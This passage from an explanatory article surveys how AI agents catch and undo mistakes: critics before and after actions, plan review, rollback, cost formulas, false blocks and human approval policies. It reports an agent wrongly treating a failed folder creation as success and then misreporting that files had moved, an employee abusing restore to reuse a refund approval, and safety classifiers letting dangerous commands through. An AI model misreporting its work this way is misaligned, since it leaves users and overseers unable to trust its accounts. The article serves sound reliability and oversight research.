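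A restored agent can also reuse a permission. Suppose a manager approves one refund, the agent issues it, and the agent is then restored to a checkpoint saved just after the approval. Its context will still show the approval as unused, and a second refund may go through unless the service keeps its own record of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with an employee who deliberately misused the restore function, but an honest agent could also reuse an approval by mistake.

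The researchers propose keeping a log outside the agent that records its irreversible calls. After a restore, a model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent was repeating an earlier transfer, the system would return the original reply without sending more money. If the recipient or amount had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They haven't built or tested this system, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge whether two calls are equivalent.

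AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by using recorded results for the steps before the checkpoint. But outside actions taken after the checkpoint have still happened, and the restored context no longer includes them, so the agent's note may be the only sign that Dana has already paid.

### When an undo fails

An undo can fail like any other action. If Dana's card has expired by the time the shop tries to recover a mistaken refund, the compensating charge won't go through. Or if the shop refunds her $15 for the failed exchange, receives no confirmation and tries again, she may get $30. To prevent such duplicates, compensating actions need idempotency keys as much as the original actions do.

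A failure partway through a series of undo steps can leave the task half undone. In Perera and colleagues' published procedure for RAC, the undo stops at the first failed compensation, and the system reports the error to the user. If the $15 refund failed, RAC would stop before cancelling order 4502, and the shop would have an open order for a kettle it can't supply. Sah and colleagues include faults during compensation in their classification of failures, but UndoBench doesn't test them.

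A person who takes over at that point needs to know which steps the system has completed, which it has undone and which remain uncertain. The log can provide this, whereas the agent's own account may be wrong. In Dana's case, the log would show a $15 charge, a refund with an unknown outcome and an order still waiting for cancellation. The person could check with the payment service whether the refund went through before sending another.

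## The two approaches tested on the same tasks

Most studies of agents' mistakes test a single approach, and each uses its own tasks and models, so their success rates can't show whether it is better to check Dana's refund before or after it runs. A fair comparison would keep the agent, the tasks and the critic the same and change only when the critic acts. Few studies come close to this, and most of those also change something else.

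### GUI-Critic-R1

Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in a paper that shares the title *Look Before You Leap* with Althoubi's, tested critics both before and after execution. They also trained one of their own, GUI-Critic-R1, to check actions on a phone before they run. It receives the user's instruction, the agent's earlier actions, the proposed action and a screenshot with the target of the tap marked in red. It then writes:

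1. **Observation.** What the screen shows, ignoring the user's request.
2. **Possible result.** What the action will probably do.
3. **Critique.** Whether that would help with the task, and why.
4. **Verdict.** "Correct" or "incorrect".
5. **Suggestion.** A better action, if the proposed one is wrong.

In one example, the user wants to rename an audio recording and the agent proposes tapping the delete button. The critic rejects the tap, and the agent uses the critique and suggestion to choose again.

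The researchers took correct actions from public recordings of phone use. To get realistic mistakes, they had a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choose actions in the same situations and kept the wrong ones. They discarded examples where GPT-4o disagreed with the label, which left about 11,000. Models wrote reasoning for 6,000 of these without seeing the right answer, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that reached it.

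They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

*r* = 0.8 × *r*(verdict) + 0.1 × *r*(suggestion) + 0.1 × *r*(format)

The suggestion was rewarded if another model judged that it matched the correct action. When the researchers replaced the realistic mistakes with random wrong actions, accuracy on their first test set fell from 69.2% to 50.5%.

The critics judged proposed actions from three test sets with these accuracies:

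| Test set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | GPT-4o | GUI-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions (656 actions) | 54.9% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| New phone apps (114) | 57.0% | 62.3% | 58.8% |
| Websites (418) | 59.1% | 68.5% | 63.1% |

GPT-4o was more accurate on two of the three sets, but GUI-Critic-R1 made better suggestions on all three. On the new instructions, for example, its suggestions matched the correct action 52.4% of the time, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4o's. The accuracy figures don't separate misses from false blocks.

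### The live test

Wanyan and colleagues then added the critics to a working agent on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone. They used almost the same prompt at both points. The critic that acted after execution saw screenshots from before and after the action, so it didn't have to predict the result, and it suggested a remedy instead of a replacement. The researchers ran the test with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the agent and repeated it with GPT-4o:

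| Critic | Success, Qwen agent | Fewer steps, Qwen agent | Success, GPT-4o agent | Fewer steps, GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | 23.9% | – |
| GPT-4o, after execution | 25.0% | 18.3% | 26.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o, before execution | 22.4% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before execution | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | 32.4% |
| GUI-Critic-R1, before execution | 27.6% | 31.8% | 29.4% | 46.2% |

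The two GPT-4o rows come closest to isolating the effect of timing, and GPT-4o did slightly better as a critic after execution than before it. According to the researchers, a critic acting before execution must predict what a tap will do, and GPT-4o had too little knowledge of phone apps to do this reliably. Its wrong predictions sometimes misled the agent. After execution, the critic could read the result from the screen.

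The paper's efficiency measure, "fewer steps", covers only tasks where the agent had the same outcome with and without the critic. It is the share of those tasks that took fewer steps with the critic. Checking beforehand did better on this measure, since a blocked mistake doesn't have to be undone. But the measure doesn't show how many steps the critic saved or how often it added steps, and it leaves out the critic's own model calls. It also counts a failed task as an improvement if the agent fails in fewer steps with the critic.

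The differences in success rate are small. With the Qwen agent, 22.4%, 25.0% and 27.6% correspond to 26, 29 and 32 of the 116 tasks. The standard error of one such rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 116), or about four percentage points. A paired test would be more sensitive because all the critics worked on the same tasks, but it requires knowing which tasks' outcomes changed. If GUI-Critic-R1 turned six failures into successes and no successes into failures, its gain over no critic would have a *p*-value of 0.03. If it turned seven failures into successes and one success into a failure, the *p*-value would be 0.07. The three-task gap between GPT-4o's two positions can't reach significance even in the best case. The order was the same with the second agent, which adds some support, although that agent was tested on the same tasks.

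The test also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of training. GUI-Critic-R1, which checks actions before execution, did better than GPT-4o checking them afterward, but GUI-Critic-R1 was specially trained, and the test included no trained critic that checked after execution.

### A trained critic after execution

In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to check each action after it is taken. In a single call, the critic writes down what the action required and what it should have changed, then compares this with screenshots from before and after. A step passes only if the action had its intended effect and that effect helps with the task. For example, if the user wants an alarm, opening the time picker passes even though the alarm isn't set yet.

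Q-Reflector judged 82.2% of 1,082 recorded AndroidWorld steps correctly, compared with 70.3% for GPT-5.2. Q-Reflector caught 76.1% of the bad steps and rejected 13.2% of the good ones. GPT-5.2 caught 95.1% of the bad steps but rejected almost half of the good ones, so a critic can raise many false alarms even when it can see the result of an action.

Guo and colleagues also tested Q-Reflector on 117 live phone tasks. It raised one agent's success rate from 29.1% without a critic to 46.2%, a gain of 20 tasks, and another's from 21.4% to 35.9%. With GPT-5.2, the best of the other critics for the first agent, that agent's rate was 42.7%. Training therefore also helps critics that check actions after execution, which weakens the case that GUI-Critic-R1 leads because it checks them beforehand. But the agents and live tasks differ from those in Wanyan and colleagues' test, and neither study tested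 trained critics both before and after execution.

### Reviewing a plan before acting

A check can also come earlier, when the agent has a plan but hasn't started on it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, move reflection to this point:

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. A reviewer, which uses the same model, compares the plan with a list of common planning errors.
3. If it finds a serious error, it revises the plan.
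4. The agent carries out the plan. If it gets stuck, it writes a new one, which goes through the same review.

To make the list, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of 100 questions and had a model compare successful and failed attempts at the same question. The list covers three errors: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, persisting with an unsuitable tool, and relying on search snippets without reading the page.

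They compared PreFlect with Reflexion and with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output. All the methods in the table used the same agent framework and tools and had a limit of 20 steps. The tests were 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 100 factual questions from SimpleQA:

| Method | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
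|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 46.1% | 50.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Reflexion | 49.7% | 52.7% | 79% | 78% |
| Self-Refine | 49.7% | 50.9% | 78% | 81% |
| PreFlect | 58.2% | 59.4% | 83% | 81% |

PreFlect's lead on GAIA comes partly from re-planning during the run. Without it, the score with GPT-4.1 fell to 51.5%, or 85 tasks, compared with 82 for Reflexion. Re-planning responds to results the agent has already seen, so it is partly a form of repair. Without the list of errors, PreFlect's score fell to 50.3%.

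One GAIA task shows how the parts work together. The agent needed to find the meaning of a symbol on a defunct personal website. After 14 steps, its failed searches prompted a new plan to retrieve an image of the site from a web archive. The reviewer prevented another failure by pointing out that the agent's tool couldn't retrieve images. The reviewer then changed the plan to reading the archived page's source code, which led to the answer.

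The reviewer flagged serious errors in 74.4% of the plans it examined. Many of these may have been false alarms, because a flagged plan might still have succeeded. A false alarm at this stage does relatively little harm, though, because the agent receives a revised plan and carries on.

Running all the GAIA tasks with GPT-4.1 cost $54.48 with PreFlect and $46.31 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The difference is about five cents per task, enough for about 25,000 input tokens or 6,000 output tokens at the paper's prices. Making the list of errors beforehand took another 300 runs.

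### Reflecting before and after each action

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, use both kinds of reflection in simulated and real robots. Their method, Reflective Test-Time Planning, works as follows:

1. **Propose.** One model suggests several possible actions.
2. **Score.** A second model assesses each action and scores it from 0 to 100. The robot carries out the one with the highest score.
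3. **Assess.** A third model describes what happened and why.
4. **Look back.** At certain points, such as when the robot leaves a room or keeps failing, the third model scores earlier actions again in light of what has happened since.
5. **Learn.** The system adjusts the weights of the first two models during the task. An action with a new score *s* earns a reward of 2*s*/100 − 1, so a score above 50 makes the action more likely in future and a score below 50 makes it less likely.

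Reviewing earlier actions catches mistakes that aren't apparent at first. For example, if the robot puts a small object in the only compartment big enough for a larger one, the placement looks successful until the robot has to place the larger object.

The researchers removed each kind of reflection in turn. In the household tasks, the robot had to find, choose and arrange objects across several rooms. In the cupboard test, it had to fit objects into compartments:

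| Reflection | Household tasks completed | Objects fitted in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.4% | 44.5% |
| Before each action only | 12.5% | 45.2% |
| After each action only | 11.5% | 53.5% |
| Both | 33.7% | 60.2% |

Scoring actions beforehand helped little on its own in either test. The researchers found that without feedback from results, the scores were overconfident and inaccurate. Reflecting afterwards helped on its own in the cupboard test but hardly at all in the household tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because the robot learned little from badly chosen actions. Reflexion completed 9.9% of the household tasks and Self-Refine completed 11.2%.

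These results don't isolate the effect of timing either, because removing reflection after each action also stops the models from learning during the task. The samples are also small, since the published percentages imply between 31 and 63 tasks in each of the four household categories.

The full method took about three times as long per step as the system with neither kind of reflection. Extra time alone didn't explain the gain. When the researchers gave the simpler system three times as many steps, it completed 8.5% of the household tasks, compared with 8.8% under the normal limit. (The paper gives 10.4% for the same system elsewhere.) Looking back only at certain points also worked better than training on the assessment made after every step, which gave 15.6% success and took about four times as much extra computation.

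Human reviewers rated 98% of the assessments written after execution as factually correct and 95% as correct about causes. The assessments were far more accurate about causes than the old Reflexion logs, which contained invented ones. The models that wrote the assessments had special training and received feedback from the simulator on whether each action had worked.

### Comparisons from late 2026

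*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared three kinds of agent on the same 40 planning tasks, such as assigning patients to hospital beds or data traffic to servers. The first was a plain ReAct agent, the second had a critic that reviewed every action before it ran, and the third wrote itself a lesson after each incorrectly written call. A hidden program checked every action, and the run ended if one broke the task's rules, for example by overloading a server.

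Neither addition improved on the plain agent with any of the four models. Average success was 23.1% for the plain agent, 20.6% with written lessons and 19.4% with the critic. An invalid action ended 66% of runs with the critic, compared with 67% for the plain agent. The agent with the critic also ran out of calls in 15.0% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the plain agent, because every rejected proposal counted towards the limit. The plain agent used an average of 25,600 tokens per run, the agent with written lessons 28,700 and the agent with the critic 45,100.

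The critic received only the information the agent had already received and couldn't look up the current state. The agents could look it up but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The test also put repair at a disadvantage because the worst mistakes ended the run before the agent could correct them. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were old by then. The differences were too small to be statistically significant.

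Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, used newer models to compare early repair with late repair. Their monitor measures how uncertain the model was at each step and estimates how much a correction would help. In one version, it sends the agent advice during the run. In the other, it waits until the run is over, chooses the most promising step, returns the environment to that point and gives the advice there. Both versions act after a mistake has run, so this isn't a test of blocking. The tasks involved writing code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld), household chores (ALFWorld) and shopping (WebShop):

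| Tasks and model | No intervention | Advice during the run | Rollback after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma 4 31B | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.6 35B | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 31B | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 35B | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.6 35B | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

Waiting until the run finished helped most in the household tasks, probably because the monitor could then compare every step. Outside a simulator, however, the system would need to be able to undo everything that happened after the chosen step.

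Intervening too often did harm, as in Vasudev and colleagues' tests. When the system intervened in every AppWorld run, Qwen's success rate fell by 9.9 points. Li and colleagues therefore set the monitor's threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbed. They also found that the best place to intervene often differed from where the mistake occurred. In AppWorld runs that could be rescued, advice helped most in the middle, but the first error tended to come in the last third.

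Other recent results also depend on the setting. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), adding verification lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score on OSWorld's desktop tasks from 66.0% to 63.1%, but removing verification cut accuracy on office tasks in a set of Windows tests from 32.6% to 11.6%. *Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution* (2026) found that a verifier alone added 0.07 points to an agent's score, while a more informative history of the run added 6.5 points. HiViG's progress summaries also helped more than its checks.

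Some of the best recent results come from an agent that checks at both points, mostly with ordinary code. The openJiuwen team at Huawei (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, describes a system that works like this:

- **Before the first action**, a separate agent that can only read inspects the files and programs the task names. It can declare the task impossible only if it has evidence.
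- **Before each click or keystroke**, the harness confirms that it can bring the right window to the front. It also refuses a call that keeps failing in the same way.
- **After each desktop action**, the tool reports success or failure, and a successful click or keystroke also returns a new picture of the window. The agent can read a saved file back from the disk instead of judging it from the screen.

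The system completed 93.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. That was 10.1 percentage points more than Anthropic's own agent achieved with the same model. Apart from the inspection at the start, the checks needed no extra model calls. The system also manages what stays in the model's context, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the checks.

### The approaches side by side

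The costs below leave out any one-time training.

| Approach | What it must predict | Typical errors | Hallucination risk | Cost in calls and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic before each action | The action's result and whether the user wants it | Blocks right actions; passes wrong ones that look valid | Invented requirements, permissions or results, which nobody can test if the action never runs | One or more calls per action, plus a new proposal after each block; can save repair steps |
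| Review of the plan | Which parts of the plan will fail | Flags workable plans; misses problems that appear only during the run | Invented obstacles | One or two calls per plan |
| Critic after each action | Whether the visible result will help later | Rejects useful preparation; misses delayed or hidden effects | Misread results, though the critic can check them against evidence | About one call per action, plus steps to repair mistakes |
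| Reflection and retry | Whether a new approach will avoid the failure | Repairs the wrong problem; repeats the mistake | Invented causes, which can stay in memory and mislead later attempts | At least one call per failure, plus the steps of another attempt |
| Rollback or compensation | Whether the undo will work and what else it will affect | Erases later work; leaves effects in place or repeats them | False claims that a repair worked or is impossible | Few or no model calls if code does the work; undo steps, plus any work the agent must redo |

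## Calculating which approach an action calls for

None of the tested approaches is best in every case, because much depends on the action. A developer could choose an approach for each kind of action by estimating how much harm its mistakes would do and how much effort checks and repairs would take. Few studies attempt this. Fang and colleagues, for example, add up misses and false alarms without weighting them, and note that weighting them properly usually takes experts in each field. An unweighted total counts letting a wrong purchase through as no worse than interrupting a correct one.

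The formulas and prices below are invented for illustration. Suppose Dana's shop lets its agent add $10 store credits to customers' accounts as an apology for late deliveries. The shop can cancel a mistaken credit until the customer spends it.

### The expected cost of each approach

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a proposed credit is wrong | 2% |
| *H* | Loss if the mistake stands | $10 |
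| *k* | Cost of checking one action | 1¢ |
| *s* | Share of wrong actions that the check catches | 80% |
| *v* | Cost of revising a wrong action after a block | 50¢ |
| *f* | False-block rate | 5% |
| *b* | Cost of a false block | $1 |
| *m* | Cost of looking at the result | 1¢ |
| *d* | Chance of noticing a mistake in time | 90% |
| *r* | Chance that a repair works | 95% |
| *R* | Cost of attempting a repair | 50¢ |
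| *L* | Loss that remains after a successful repair | 20¢ |

If the shop checks each credit before execution, the expected cost per action is

*C* = *k* + *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + *psv* + (1 − *p*)*fb*

The check itself costs 1 cent, the mistakes it misses cost 4 cents, the revisions after it catches a mistake cost 0.8 cents, and the false blocks cost 4.9 cents, for a total of 10.7 cents.

If the shop lets every credit run and repairs the mistakes, the expected cost is

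*C* = *m* + *p*[*dR* + *drL* + (1 − *dr*)*H*]

The shop always pays to look at the result. When a credit is wrong and the shop notices in time, it also pays for a repair. It then bears either the small remaining loss or, if the repair fails, the full $10. On average, this comes to 5.1 cents, less than half the cost of checking beforehand.

If nobody can cancel the credit, checking before the action becomes the cheaper approach. Looking at the results afterward without attempting a repair would cost 21 cents per action, and checking first would cost half that.

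Using both approaches on the cancellable credit costs 8.5 cents, more than repair alone. The check saves 3.3 cents in losses and repairs but adds 6.7 cents in other costs, including 4.9 cents from false blocks.

### Rare mistakes and frequent false alarms

As in the earlier example of 1,000 refunds, about three in four blocks here stop a correct action. The cause is the *base rate*, meaning how common mistakes are. Only 20% of blocks would stop a correct credit if one credit in five were wrong, compared with 97% if two in 1,000 were wrong.

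At these prices, using the check as well as repair saves money only if more than about 4.6% of the proposed credits are wrong, so a check can stop being worth its cost as the agent improves.

When a check reports an error, it is more likely to be right if errors are common. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that checked their own solutions to difficult command-line tasks. When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, probably in part because so many first solutions were wrong.

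False blocks also add up over a run. If the false-block rate is *f*, the chance of at least one false block in *n* right actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, 92% of runs with 50 right actions would contain at least one. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode, 18% would. To keep that share to 10%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.2%.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, set the limit for a whole run instead. Their monitor watches a desktop agent without making any model calls of its own. At each step it turns signs of trouble, such as unusually long outputs or phrases like "going in circles", into a score *S*ₜ and updates a running total:

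*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using successful runs. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it raised them in 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures, typically with 31 steps left. But when the researchers changed the agent's planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled, so a developer would have to set the threshold again after such a change.

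The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. In the same study, stopping the run at each alarm reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3%. Calling in a stronger model instead raised it to 84.5%, although that figure includes second attempts at the flagged tasks.

### Choosing a check

Because false blocks can cost so much, the most sensitive check may not be the best. The table applies the prices above to four checks. The middle two use the rates Anthropic reported for the first stage of auto mode's classifier and for both stages together.

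| Check | Wrong actions caught | False blocks | Cost of check alone | Cost with repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 5% | 10.7¢ | 8.5¢ |
| Auto mode, first stage | 93.4% | 8.5% | 11.6¢ | 11.5¢ |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 5.6¢ | 3.9¢ |
| Exact rules | 50% | 0% | 11.5¢ | 4.6¢ |

Both stages together miss more mistakes than the first stage alone but cost about half as much. Without repair, the first stage alone would be better only if a mistake cost more than about $39.

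The last row uses rates from Althoubi, whose checker tests shell commands before they run. Two exact tests check whether the command is correctly formed and whether the program it names exists. They caught half of the invalid commands and blocked no valid ones. A third test compares the command's options with the program's help text. Adding it raised detection to 95.8%, but the checker then wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid commands because the help text was incomplete or hard to read automatically. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail an exact test, but only warning the agent about those that fail the help-text test alone.

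In the illustration, exact rules work poorly as the only safeguard but well when followed by repair. They are also fast, since Althoubi's whole program took about 2.5 milliseconds per command. However, Althoubi created the invalid commands by altering valid ones, and half were of the two kinds that the exact tests can detect, whereas few of the shop's mistakes would be so easy to recognise.

Developers can also reduce false blocks by checking whether an action is still justified instead of whether the record has changed. Suppose the agent prepares a refund for Dana, and the warehouse adds a note to her order before the refund runs. A check for any change to the record would block the refund, while a check for whether the shop still owes her the money would let it through. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of check on a real database. After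 harmless changes, the first kind blocked 80% of the actions and the second blocked none. Neither let an unsafe action through under the conditions that the rules covered, but the second kind missed all five hazards that its rules did not cover.

### How the size of the loss changes the choice

A larger possible loss, *H*, favours checking only if the share of mistakes the check prevents, *s*, is greater than the share repair would fix, *dr*. This is because each extra dollar of *H* adds *p*(1 − *s*) to the cost of checking and *p*(1 − *dr*) to the cost of repair. In the example, *s* is 0.8 and *dr* is 0.855, so a larger loss increases repair's advantage.

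Real agents may be much worse at repair. The agents Luo and colleagues studied detected 61.43% of their wrong solutions and fixed 49.36% of the ones they detected, so *dr* is only about 0.30. At those rates, repairing the credits would cost 15.7 cents per action, more than checking them would. But the rates apply to whole solutions, and cancelling a store credit is easier than fixing a faulty program.

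If nobody can repair an action, *dr* is zero, so any check that catches some mistakes becomes more worthwhile as the potential loss grows. Small losses may still not justify a check. If the shop emailed gift-card codes instead of adding credits, this check would save more than it cost only if a mistake cost over $4.19.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that rely on information saved in earlier sessions. In its example, an agent stored a delivery address 60 days ago. It can reasonably use the address to send routine documents, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the best choice shifts as the possible loss grows, from acting to checking first, and then to declining without checking.

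Declining to act can be the best choice because an action that passes the check may still be wrong. In the gift-card example, 0.43% of the codes that pass are mistakes. If declining costs $1, the same as a false block, it becomes cheaper than checking and acting once a mistake would cost more than about $233. Wang and colleagues also point out that a check is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does.

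In tests in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools, a system based on this reasoning spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. A simpler version for AppWorld's simulated apps saved 21.3%, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the loss left after a successful repair, *L*, stays at 20 cents however large *H* is, but it will often grow with *H*. PocketOS recovered its data, for example, but the rental firms had already spent a day without their bookings. If a fraction *λ* of the full loss remains after repair, a larger loss favours checking once *s* exceeds *dr*(1 − *λ*). In the example, this happens when 6.4% of the loss remains. If 10% remains, checking becomes cheaper for losses above about $79.

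Repair also costs more when later steps depend on the mistake. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models what happens when one action in a plan of *n* actions breaks. Every action that relies on it, directly or indirectly, may need another look. If the broken action is equally likely to be any of them, the average number to recheck, including the broken action itself, is

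1 + *D*/*n*

where *D* counts the pairs of actions in which one depends on the other. If each of 20 steps depends on the one before, the average is 10.5. If the plan consists of four separate chains of five steps, it is 3.

If rechecking each action cost 50 cents and the other values stayed the same, repair would cost 13.7 cents per action in the single chain and 6.9 cents in the separate ones. Checking beforehand would cost 10.7 cents, which is less than repair in the single chain but more than repair in the separate ones. These figures assume that nobody notices the mistake until the plan is finished. Tewari concludes that an agent should repair shallow damage, make a new plan after deep damage, and give up if even a new plan would cost more than it is worth. These results come from mathematics and numerical tests, not trials with agents.

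A mistake's cause can also make it harder to notice and repair, but the formulas use the same *d* and *r* for every mistake. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then took the empty old folder as confirmation that the move had succeeded. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly argues that recovery may need to rely on logs, backups and other controls outside the agent.

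The repair formula also leaves out false alarms after execution. If 5% of correct credits led to an unnecessary 50-cent repair, the cost of repair would rise from 5.1 to 7.6 cents. It would rise further if the shop took credits away from customers who deserved them.

### Checks that share the agent's errors

The 8.5-cent figure for using both approaches assumes that the shop is as likely to notice a mistake the check missed as any other mistake. If the check and the later review relied on the same faulty delivery records, and the shop noticed only half of the mistakes the check missed, the combined cost would rise to 9.9 cents.

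Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for such overlap. If two checks have miss rates *q*₁ and *q*₂, the chance that both miss the same mistake is

*q*₁*q*₂ + ρ√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) √(*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The researchers had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written answers. With that correlation, two checks that miss 10% and 20% of wrong refunds would jointly miss 5%, compared with 2% if their misses were unrelated.

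Using a model from a different developer as the checker may help less than expected. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the same activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model mattered more than its family. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

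These studies had models answer the same questions, but a checker can do a different job from the agent, even if both use the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that such a checker can focus on one claim in finished work, or compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree. It still won't catch a mistake if it never examines the relevant claim or if the evidence can't settle the question. A second check of the shop's credits would be more useful if it used the courier's records instead of the agent's notes.

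### When to ask a person

A person may know things that the agent and its checker don't, but human review costs money, and reviewers become less attentive the more they review. Suppose an employee reviews every gift-card code that has passed the check, at a cost of 50 cents each. If the employee catches 90% of the remaining mistakes, the review pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than about $130. In Anthropic's study, testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier had let through. At that rate, the review would pay for itself only if a mistake would cost more than about $2,300.

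Many users avoid reviewing actions altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a user may have to approve a setup script without seeing what it will do.

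Letting users write their own rules doesn't solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people decided in advance which actions an agent could take and which it had to ask about. The agent carried out 148 actions that went too far, and the users had approved 133 of them when asked. Their rules had mostly worked as written, but requiring an agent to ask only postpones the user's decision.

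### A policy for each kind of action

These calculations suggest four policies:

| Kind of action | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing, or a mistake would cost little | Let it run and log it | Looking up an order |
| The system can restore the earlier state | Save the state, run the action and inspect the result | Editing a product description |
| Repair is uncertain or impossible, and the loss would be moderate | Check first, then inspect the result | Emailing a gift-card code |
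| Repair is impossible and the loss would be large | Ask a person, and show them what the action will do | Sending customer records to another company |

Saving the state before an action often costs much less than it is worth. In the store-credit example, being able to repair mistakes reduces the expected cost per action from 20 cents, with no safeguard, to 5.1 cents. A backup that made repair possible would therefore be worth up to about 15 cents per action.

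Several published policies make similar distinctions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The system always blocks some actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. Claude Code's classifier doesn't check low-risk actions and is designed never to approve certain others, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service. The user must leave auto mode or run the command personally to go ahead with one of those.

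Waghmare and Sufi base their suggested policy on reversibility alone, so an agent would need explicit authorisation for any email to an outsider. That makes sense for an email containing customer records, but a mistake in a delivery estimate would probably do less harm than interrupting someone to approve it. Frequent requests for approval could also make people less attentive to serious ones.

The right policy can also change during a run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests considering the risk that has built up over a session, as well as whether an action can be undone. For example, if the shop's agent had already issued several unusual credits that day, the system could start checking credits it would normally let through. The paper offers this as an idea for research and doesn't test it.

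Singapore's framework for AI agents, published by the government agency IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. The shop could test this by occasionally planting a request that its staff should refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers. Its ordinary records would show how often staff said no, but not how many mistakes they had approved.
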